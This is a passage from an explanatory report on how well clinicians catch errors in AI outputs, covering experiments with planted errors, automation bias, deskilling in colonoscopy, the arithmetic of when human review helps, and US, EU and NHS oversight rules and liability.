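Newer research on language models in radiology has similarly mixed results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 experiment, found that physicians' accuracy was 5.0 percentage points higher with a standard answer from the model and 2.5 points higher with a list of possible diagnoses. Both gains were small enough to be due to chance, and the effect depended strongly on the format of the advice.

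Some older evidence comes from the care of real patients. Electrocardiogram (ECG) machines record the heart's electrical activity and print an automatic interpretation. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases in which the machine had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Clinicians rejected the other three quarters or so, a far higher share than the doctors in the message study did. A clinician who doubts an ECG reading can check the tracing, which is printed on the same page.

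### Intensive care doctors who stopped most unsafe doses

The best experimental result for human checking comes from a London study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 38 intensive care doctors to treat six patients with sepsis in a simulated intensive care room, which had a working monitor, a paper chart, a mannequin to examine and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the doctor chose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then displayed an AI recommendation, and the doctor could change the doses.

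The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Four of the six were safe, and two were unsafe because they proposed far too much or far too little of one or both treatments. One unsafe recommendation was to increase the vasopressor dramatically in a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The first recommendation was always safe, to establish some trust. After each recommendation, the doctor had to state whether they would intervene if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

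The doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations (confidence interval 75 to 91 percent). The study's abstract reports 92 percent, which also counts doctors who let the recommendation stand but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Festor and colleagues reason that the colleague would most likely have rejected it. They may be right, but doctors asked for a second opinion in 40 percent of cases before seeing any AI advice, so a request did not always mean they had noticed something wrong. The 83 percent figure is the better estimate of what these doctors caught themselves.

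The doctors also stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations, or about 44 of 152, compared with about 63 of the 76 unsafe ones. A third of the advice in this experiment was unsafe, and at that rate they stopped more bad advice than good. If they stopped the same percentages when only 5 percent of the advice was unsafe, they would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and about 276 safe ones in every 1,000 recommendations. They would stop equal numbers of each if about 26 percent of the advice were unsafe.

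Not all of those 276 overrides would harm the patient. A doctor who rejects a safe dose normally gives another dose, which may be just as safe. The doctors in the study chose widely different doses for the same patient even before they saw the AI's, and nobody knows the ideal dose in sepsis. Stopping a dangerous overdose also matters much more than replacing one reasonable dose with another. The 29 percent would matter mainly if the AI were better than the doctors, because they would then lose a large part of its advantage.

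Junior and senior doctors stopped unsafe advice at similar rates, but juniors asked for a second opinion more often (70 percent versus 28 percent). In one of the two unsafe cases, the "nurse" then tried three times to persuade the doctor to accept the recommendation. Only two doctors, both junior, gave in.

Nineteen of the doctors wore glasses that tracked where they looked. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but not at the parts that explained the advice. They did not go back to the chart or the monitor either. They probably recognised the unsafe doses by comparing them with the dose they had just chosen, rather than by investigating how the AI had reached its answer.

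This may be the main reason they did so much better than the doctors who checked messages, but the two studies also differ in other ways. The unsafe doses were extreme. The companion paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports 93 percent agreement on which recommendations were safe when the researchers tried out the cases on other doctors beforehand. The doctors in the study had no time pressure and typically spent about seven minutes on each patient. They also had to answer a direct question about stopping each recommendation, whereas nobody asked the doctors in the message study whether each draft was safe to send.

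### Does a clinician with AI do better than either alone?

A clinician who misses many errors could still be worth having if the clinician and the AI together do better than the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies published up to June 2025 that compared clinicians working with and without a language model. Ten studies met its criteria, and few of them measured the same thing.

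Two studies that reported diagnostic accuracy pointed towards a benefit. Clinicians with AI were right 1.59 times as often, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with a large harm or a large benefit. In two other studies, which combined diagnosis and treatment decisions into one score, clinicians with AI gained 4.88 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. Even so, Wang and colleagues would expect a new study's result to fall anywhere from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of about 41. The three studies that measured time found no overall saving. AI improved the quality of documentation, but factual error rates were still between about 26 and 36 percent.

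In the studies that also tested the AI by itself, doctors using the AI did not always beat it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians were given up to six vignettes. All of the physicians had ordinary resources, and half also had a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without. The doctors gained little from the model, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who had only ordinary resources.

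Doctors who had learned to use a model gained far more. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 58 doctors, those given a language model scored 71.4 percent, compared with 42.6 percent for those without one. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Training may greatly increase what doctors gain from AI, but Qazi and colleagues found that trained doctors still follow some of its errors.

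This pattern is common outside medicine too. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from many fields. People with AI did better than people alone in 85 percent of the studies, but on average the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* reproduces the abstract of an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which similarly found that AI can help clinicians, especially junior ones, but that the combination rarely achieves its full potential.

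Clinicians add most where the AI is weak. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions, with one of three kinds of advice. Doctors who saw a plain recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3 percent of decisions, compared with 31.8 percent if they had always followed the recommendation.

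These two figures give a minimum for how often the doctors corrected bad advice. The recommendation was not the best choice in about 68 percent of decisions. Even if the doctors accepted every good recommendation, they must have replaced at least 36 percent of the others with the best treatment. If they rejected some of the good ones, the true share is higher. Sivaraman and colleagues think that weak advice prompted the doctors to reconsider their own assessment, so even a poor recommendation could lead to a better decision.

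### How far the results apply to real care

The four experiments with planted errors can be set side by side, although each measured a slightly different thing.

| Experiment | Who checked | Wrong outputs | Result for the wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, diagnostic advice | 22 doctors with flawed advice | 3 of 6 | Right diagnosis in about 62 percent (estimated from the averages) |
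| Biro and colleagues, drafted messages | 20 primary care physicians | 4 of 18 | Doctors corrected about 33 percent |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40, after 10 correct ones | Right rating in 20 to 46 percent, depending on experience |
| Festor and colleagues, drug doses | 38 intensive care doctors | 2 of 6 | Doctors stopped 83 percent |

In each experiment, about a fifth or more of the outputs were wrong. Dangerous errors are usually rarer in practice. In AHRQ's example, they appeared in 7.1 percent of drafted replies. Rare errors encourage automation complacency, so clinicians probably catch a smaller share of them in ordinary work than they did in these experiments. Biro and colleagues suspected that participants became complacent even in their simulation, because 14 of the 18 drafts were fine.

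Frequent errors also make the total harm look larger than it would be in practice. Doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues lost 14 points when half the recommendations were wrong. If one recommendation in 20 were wrong and doctors caught the same share, the loss would be about 1.4 points. So the experiments probably overstate both how well clinicians catch errors and how much harm an ordinary system would do.

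The lack of real patients probably makes these experiments underestimate how many AI errors clinicians catch. Most randomised trials of diagnostic AI have used written vignettes, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes. A doctor with a vignette can't examine the patient or ask another question, and nobody comes to harm if the answer is wrong. A family doctor who knew the child in the ketoacidosis message might have phoned the parents.

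On the other hand, participants in an experiment know that someone will examine their answers, and they don't have a waiting room full of patients. Doctors often check messages and notes in a hurry, so for these tasks I expect the lack of time pressure in experiments to matter more, and real detection rates to be lower. For bedside decisions, real detection rates could be higher or lower.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, some of whom talked to a chatbot before they saw a specialist. The researchers compared the specialists' notes with those from consultations without the chatbot and found no sign that the doctors had simply adopted its assessments. This is reassuring, but the researchers had not planted any errors, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors would have noticed one.

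All four experiments were small. In the message study, each doctor accounts for five percentage points of the result for each draft, and a different set of four errors might have produced quite different results. Small samples don't by themselves bias results in one direction, but journals and news outlets may be more likely to publish or report a small study when its result is alarming, so the published evidence could somewhat understate how often clinicians catch AI errors.

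The researchers also chose which errors to plant. Extreme drug doses are easier to notice than a plausible but wrong diagnosis, so 83 percent is probably too optimistic for subtle errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of warnings with 72 doctors, used the more recent ChatGPT-5.1 but also planted errors in three of six cases. Planted errors may not resemble those the model would make by itself.

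Better models have since replaced ChatGPT-4o. They probably make fewer errors, but clinicians probably also catch a smaller share of them. In a comparison that Medical Economics described in August 2026, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases. A group of 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of 302. Doctors who would rarely find the correct diagnosis themselves are poorly placed to reject a wrong one, although testing a suggested diagnosis is often easier than thinking of it.

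Patients can be safer with a newer model even if doctors catch a much smaller share of its errors. Suppose an older model gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong and doctors catch a third of the errors, so about 133 reach patients. If a newer model gets 40 of 1,000 cases wrong, but its errors are so plausible that doctors catch only a tenth, 36 reach patients.

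## Why is checking hard even for careful experts?

Many of the doctors who missed errors were experienced, and all those in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had been trained to judge AI answers critically, so carelessness does not explain these results well. Researchers who study automation have found better explanations, some of them decades before hospitals used AI.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how the work of industrial plant operators changes when computers take over most of it. Engineers often automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, usually watching the computer and taking over when it fails. Both tasks can be harder than the old job. Operators who ran a plant by hand knew what it was doing, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it before they took control.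 An operator who only watches has to step in without this knowledge after something has already gone wrong.

Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in having an operator monitor a computer's decisions, and called the job "an impossible task". A plant uses a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person could and takes more factors into account. The operator therefore cannot repeat the calculation as it happens, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. And if the plant uses the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator should prevail when the two disagree.

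In medicine, the argument is strongest when the clinician and the software work from the same data, as when a radiologist and an AI system read the same scan. It is weaker when the clinician has other evidence, such as a physical examination.

Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings at intervals. But people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, as Bainbridge pointed out. A hospital that requires a click or a signature on every AI output has the same problem, since clinicians can click or sign without checking the output.

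### Looking for something that is rarely there

Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could watch a display on which very little happened for only about half an hour before their attention became too poor to catch a rare signal. Bainbridge concluded that an alarm should monitor the display instead, which left the question of who would notice when the alarm stopped working.

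This limit applies better to a nurse watching a row of monitors than to a radiologist reading scans. In the classic experiments, the signal appears only briefly, so a moment's inattention can mean missing it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A drafted message also stays on the screen until its reader moves on.

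People also miss rare things that stay in view. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found much the same among breast radiologists at a large American hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the ordinary workload, slowly enough that only about 1 percent of the images the radiologists read showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers, and none reported recognising a planted case while reading it. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms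 in a single session, knowing it was a test, and missed 12 percent of the same cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed the first time.

People who rarely find a target seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting one and to stop searching sooner. These habits are sensible in everyday life, where an ambiguous sight is more likely to be something common than something rare. They also reduce false alarms. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20 percent of the healthy women's images in the clinic and 27 percent in the test session, although the difference could be due to chance.

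Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists were probably more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real, so motivation cannot explain why they missed more there than in the test session. But clinical work may involve more interruptions, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of interruptions from the effect of rarity.

A clinician checking a good AI system is also searching for a rare target, the wrong output. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports an experiment closer to this situation, although it did not involve medical images. Participants looked for target letters while a mock machine-learning model drew boxes around the supposed targets. More accurate boxes made participants faster and reduced their mistakes overall. But when a box surrounded the wrong letter, participants accepted it more often, apparently because they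 had stopped looking carefully at the letter inside.

Having several people check each output may not solve this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) combined the judgements of up to seven people who labelled the same images. This usually reduced misses, but in one experiment where only a tenth of the images contained a target, misses became more common as the group grew. If most people miss a target, a majority vote is even more likely to miss it than one person is.

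### Seeing the machine's answer first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a bias psychologists call anchoring. A clinician who reads an AI diagnosis of pneumonia before looking at the X-ray may look for signs of pneumonia, find something that could be one, and never seriously consider heart failure.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment on anchoring in which 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Every teacher could see which of the five answers were right. The correct mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' own marks missed the correct one by about 1.4 points on average if they believed a colleague had suggested it, and by about 1.6 if they believed it came from AI. After statistical adjustment, the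 error was 22 percent larger with the AI label. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

So anchoring can happen without a machine, but a machine can strengthen it. But all the teachers saw a suggested mark, so the experiment cannot show how far off they would have been without one.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined questions on which an AI model had low confidence, where a human check should be most useful. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the model answered correctly, but produced no significant gain on those it answered wrongly. When people saw the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

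An obvious remedy is to have clinicians decide before they see the AI's output. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this with 48 doctors and final-year medical students in Germany. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that was supposedly 96 percent accurate. Half of them gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's. The researchers made the AI fail more often as the test went on, so that it was right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

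Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help participants, who were right 52 percent of the time on the last ten recordings, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that they had noticed the system getting worse, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly. In the group that answered first, initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but participants became less confident in them. They seem to have responded to the growing number of disagreements with the AI partly by doubting themselves.

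This appears to conflict with the London sepsis experiment, in which doctors also decided before seeing the AI's recommended dose but stopped most of the unsafe recommendations. The unsafe doses in that experiment were extreme, whereas a faint heart murmur is hard to be sure about. Deciding first may mainly protect clinicians who are confident in their decision. The heart-sound experiment was also rather artificial. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, none could examine a patient, and a real system would seldom fail so quickly.

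### What an opaque system leaves out

An AI output can also be wrong because the software lacked a fact. In *Automation complacency*, Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a program that recommends when patients can leave hospital. It might recommend sending a patient home for physiotherapy although the patient cannot walk even on level ground and would have to climb stairs to enter the building and reach the bedroom. The recommendation could still be reasonable given the data in the record.

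A clinician who thinks about the stairs can easily reject this recommendation, but nothing in the output reminds them of the stairs. The output looks the same whether the software took the patient's home into account or had no information about it. Saadeh and colleagues complain that clinicians cannot see which data contributed to such recommendations.

Opacity causes trouble even for a clinician who has all the relevant facts. Suppose a patient has a moderate sepsis score and a high blood lactate, which is a warning sign. If the score already includes the lactate, a doctor who raises their estimate of the risk because of the lactate counts the same evidence twice. If the score does not include it, a doctor who leaves the estimate alone ignores that evidence. The doctor can avoid both mistakes only by knowing what went into the score, so a list of inputs, such as the one on the TREWS screen,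 helps.

A colleague's mistakes often come with clues. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's error usually shows in the history they missed, the examination they did not do, or "the uncertainty in their voice". Seventeen of the 22 people interviewed worried that AI may give a wrong answer with as much confidence as a right one. Doctors learn over many years how an unsure colleague sounds, and the interviews suggest that this skill stops working with AI. These are opinions, however, and don't measure how many errors clinicians catch.

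### Explanations that do not reveal the error

If clinicians miss errors because they cannot see how the software reached its output, explanations of how it did so might help. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They assessed some patients without AI predictions, some with predictions from an ordinary model, and some with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

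Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| AI predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2.3 points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be anything from a small additional harm to a fairly useful improvement. The result is discouraging because some of the clues were obvious. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

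An explanation of this kind shows which part of an image influenced the prediction, but it does not show what the software inferred from that part, and it cannot show information the software never received. If the software misclassifies fluid from heart failure as pneumonia, the explanation will probably highlight the lungs, as it would if the diagnosis were right. Even when the highlighted area is plainly wrong, the clinician has to look at it, realise it is irrelevant and discard the prediction. In the London study, doctors wearing eye-tracking glasses did not look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe.

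The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues ended in January 2023, but newer results are not much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's predictions and 88.5 percent when they also had explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant. These figures combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they do not show whether explanations helped when it was wrong.

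The same review describes an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts. They understood and trusted the AI more when it showed them how an image would have to differ for the prediction to change. More trust is useful only when the output is right. A hospital that chose the type of explanation that clinicians said they trusted most could end up with the one that makes errors hardest to catch.

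Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences, which a doctor can compare with the patient's history. This should make some errors easier to find, but a model can also write a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that most research has measured whether the models' diagnoses are correct and neglected how their explanations influence doctors. We therefore still have little evidence on whether the explanations help doctors more than they mislead them.

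### Losing the skill that checking requires

To recognise a wrong output, a clinician usually needs some ability to do the task without the machine. Bainbridge warned that this ability fades. People recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and they acquire it by acting and seeing what happens. The first people to monitor an automated plant had run it by hand and still had those skills, but their successors would lack them. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

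The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

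The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, working without AI, they found one in 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This observational study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the drop, including the doctors' heavier workload. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous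 growths* that busier and more tired doctors might have found less. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect how many adenomas they found.

The patients may have differed too. The second group included more men, who have more adenomas, so doctors would be expected to find more. But its patients were also slightly younger, which would be expected to reduce the number found. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients, so the adjustment could not account for every difference between the groups.

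Another figure from the same study also makes loss of skill a less certain explanation. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is still below the 28.4 percent they had found before they had AI at all. Such systems usually increase detection. Either the doctors had become so much less attentive that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. (The difference between 25.3 and 28.4 percent was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it may also be chance.)

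Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9 percent before and 36.3 percent after. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors at one centre for three years and also found no decline in examinations without AI.

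These results may be compatible with the Polish ones. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after the AI was no longer available. Doctors might search less thoroughly while they are used to having help, then recover once they know it is gone. Osmani also asked whether the Polish doctors had lost a skill in just three months or had only changed their habits. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

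The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy is suggestive but inconsistent. It also does not address Bainbridge's larger worry about people who never learn to do the work unaided, because even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before joining the study.

### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

These mechanisms help explain an odd result, which is that a human check can become less useful, and even harmful, as the AI improves.

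Recall that review raises accuracy only if the clinician fixes more errors than they introduce. If *e* is the share of wrong outputs, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overrides (*w* in the earlier formula), and the clinician puts right every error they detect, this means that

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

In an invented example, a clinician reviews 1,000 AI outputs, of which 2 percent are wrong. The clinician detects 60 percent of the errors and wrongly overrides 3 percent of the correct outputs. The clinician therefore fixes 12 of the 20 errors and misses 8, but also spoils about 29 of the 980 correct outputs. The review increases the number of wrong results from 20 to about 37.

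The next table keeps the same clinician and changes only the quality of the AI. All figures are illustrative and refer to 1,000 outputs.

| Wrong AI outputs | Errors fixed | Errors missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 27 | 67 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 29 | 37 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 | 34 |

This clinician improves the results only if the AI is wrong more than about 4.8 percent of the time. Patients are still better off with a more accurate AI, since the last column keeps falling. But in the bottom row the clinician causes most of the remaining errors.

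A clinician's *d* and *f* change as the AI improves. *d* will probably fall, because people miss rare targets more often. But *f* may fall too, because people who trust a system overrule it less, and the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues seemed to raise fewer false alarms when cancer was rare. If *d* fell to 40 percent and *f* to 0.5 percent in the example with 20 errors, the clinician would fix 8 errors and introduce about 5, so review would again be worthwhile. Better AI therefore does not always make review harmful, and a hospital needs to measure both rates.

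The harmful case occurred in the heart-sound experiment, where the AI was right 90 percent of the time but participants who used it were right only 81 percent of the time. Schlicker and colleagues did not report how often participants wrongly overrode correct outputs, but these figures imply a rate between about 10 and 21 percent, depending on how many of the AI's errors participants caught. Even if they had caught every error, they would have had to override fewer than about 11 percent of the correct outputs to improve on the AI.

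So far the arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed AI error does *h* times as much harm as a wrong override, review reduces total harm when

*h* × *e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

In the example where review fixed 12 errors and spoiled 29 correct outputs, review is worthwhile if a missed error is at least about two and a half times as harmful as a wrong override. That may well be true of a drug-safety check, where a missed error is a dangerous overdose and a wrong override only delays a prescription. But a wrong override can also be the more harmful mistake. If a radiologist dismisses a real cancer that the AI marked, the override is itself a missed cancer, while an AI error that the radiologist fails to catch might only lead to an unnecessary scan.

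## Who is blamed when the check fails?

Even careful clinicians miss some AI errors, so a clinician will sometimes approve an output that harms a patient. Whether a court then blames the clinician depends partly on what they were expected to do under the rules. The United States, the European Union and England all rely on professional review, but in different ways. US law exempts some software from regulation if a professional can check it. The EU will require developers and hospitals to make checking possible. In England, the health service expects the professional to make the final decision.

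### The US exemption for software that a clinician can check

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on which decision-support software Congress has excluded from the definition of a medical device. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version issued on 29 January, the exclusion covers only software that meets all four of these criteria:

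1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
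4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the recommendation when deciding about a patient.

The FDA does not regulate software that meets all four, so for these products the clinician's review in effect replaces the regulator's.

The FDA recommends that developers make independent review possible by explaining in plain language how the software works, which data they used to build it and how well it performed in studies. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data about the patient. One of the agency's examples of software that does not allow independent review is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but the clinician cannot see which parts of the patient's record it used, how the training cases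 varied by ethnicity or breast density, or which factors most affected the result.

The FDA also treats software for urgent decisions as a device, however well its developer explains it. It reasons that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias increases when there is no time to consider other information. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But if the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device. A sepsis alarm is also a device, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. So is software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, because it analyses an image. The status of drafted messages is less clear. The law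 firm Covington points out that the FDA has not addressed AI-generated referral letters or chatbots for clinicians, and has not defined "time critical".

Another law firm, Cooley, criticises the evidence behind the rule on urgent decisions. Its *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* notes that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. The FDA could have cited much better evidence, since several medical experiments have now shown that wrong AI advice misleads doctors. But those experiments did not compare hurried doctors with unhurried ones, so the claim that urgency makes the bias worse is still more a reasonable assumption than a medical finding.

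The larger weakness is that the exemption depends on what the developer intends and discloses. A developer may have to test whether clinicians can use the information, but the criteria do not set a minimum detection rate. Software could therefore qualify even if clinicians missed most of its errors.

### European duties that do not apply yet

The EU's AI Act places its oversight duties on developers and hospitals. The European Commission's *Article 14* currently requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Developers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority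 and support. Hospitals must also monitor how the system performs and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk.

These duties cover much of what critics say clinicians lack. Neither article mentions the time a reviewer needs, although a court or regulator might decide that "support" includes it. Awareness of automation bias may not help much by itself, since wrong advice misled even doctors with AI training in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

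Neither article applies to medical AI yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that developers need were late. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The second date matters more for hospitals. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the vast majority of AI medical devices need an outside body to assess them before sale, which automatically makes them high-risk.

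Even after August 2028, some systems in use will not have to comply. Cooley explains that developers can keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the deadline unless they significantly change its design. The duties for medical devices may also become lighter. The Commission can limit parts of the AI Act where device law already gives equivalent protection, and Taylor Wessing describes a December 2025 proposal to apply the Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

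Hospitals could use the extra time. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites an EU study in which only 26 percent of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for their obligations. A hospital that breaks the rules on high-risk systems could be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The fine would not compensate a harmed patient, who would still have to sue.

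### The final decision in the NHS

NHS England's *Artificial intelligence guidance for health and care professionals*, last edited in May 2026, tells professionals to use their own judgement and make the final decision about care in consultation with the patient. NHS England's longer guidance, *Artificial Intelligence*, says in discussing automated decisions that human review must be "substantial and not just a token gesture". Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* reports that professionals who use AI scribes remain fully responsible for the accuracy of the record.

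NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the health service in England. Its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* advises clinicians always to check an AI result before basing a clinical decision on it, as they would with any other test result. That comparison is a little generous to AI, because many AI tools have no equivalent of a laboratory's quality checks.

### An injured patient's claim in England

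Suppose an AI tool at an NHS hospital wrongly rates a feverish patient as low risk for sepsis. The doctor sends the patient home. The patient comes back the next day with failing organs and eventually loses a leg.

The patient's most obvious claim is that the doctor was negligent. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, a doctor has not been negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did. A later case, Bolitho, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. The patient would therefore need an expert to say that no responsible doctor would have sent them home based on that score.

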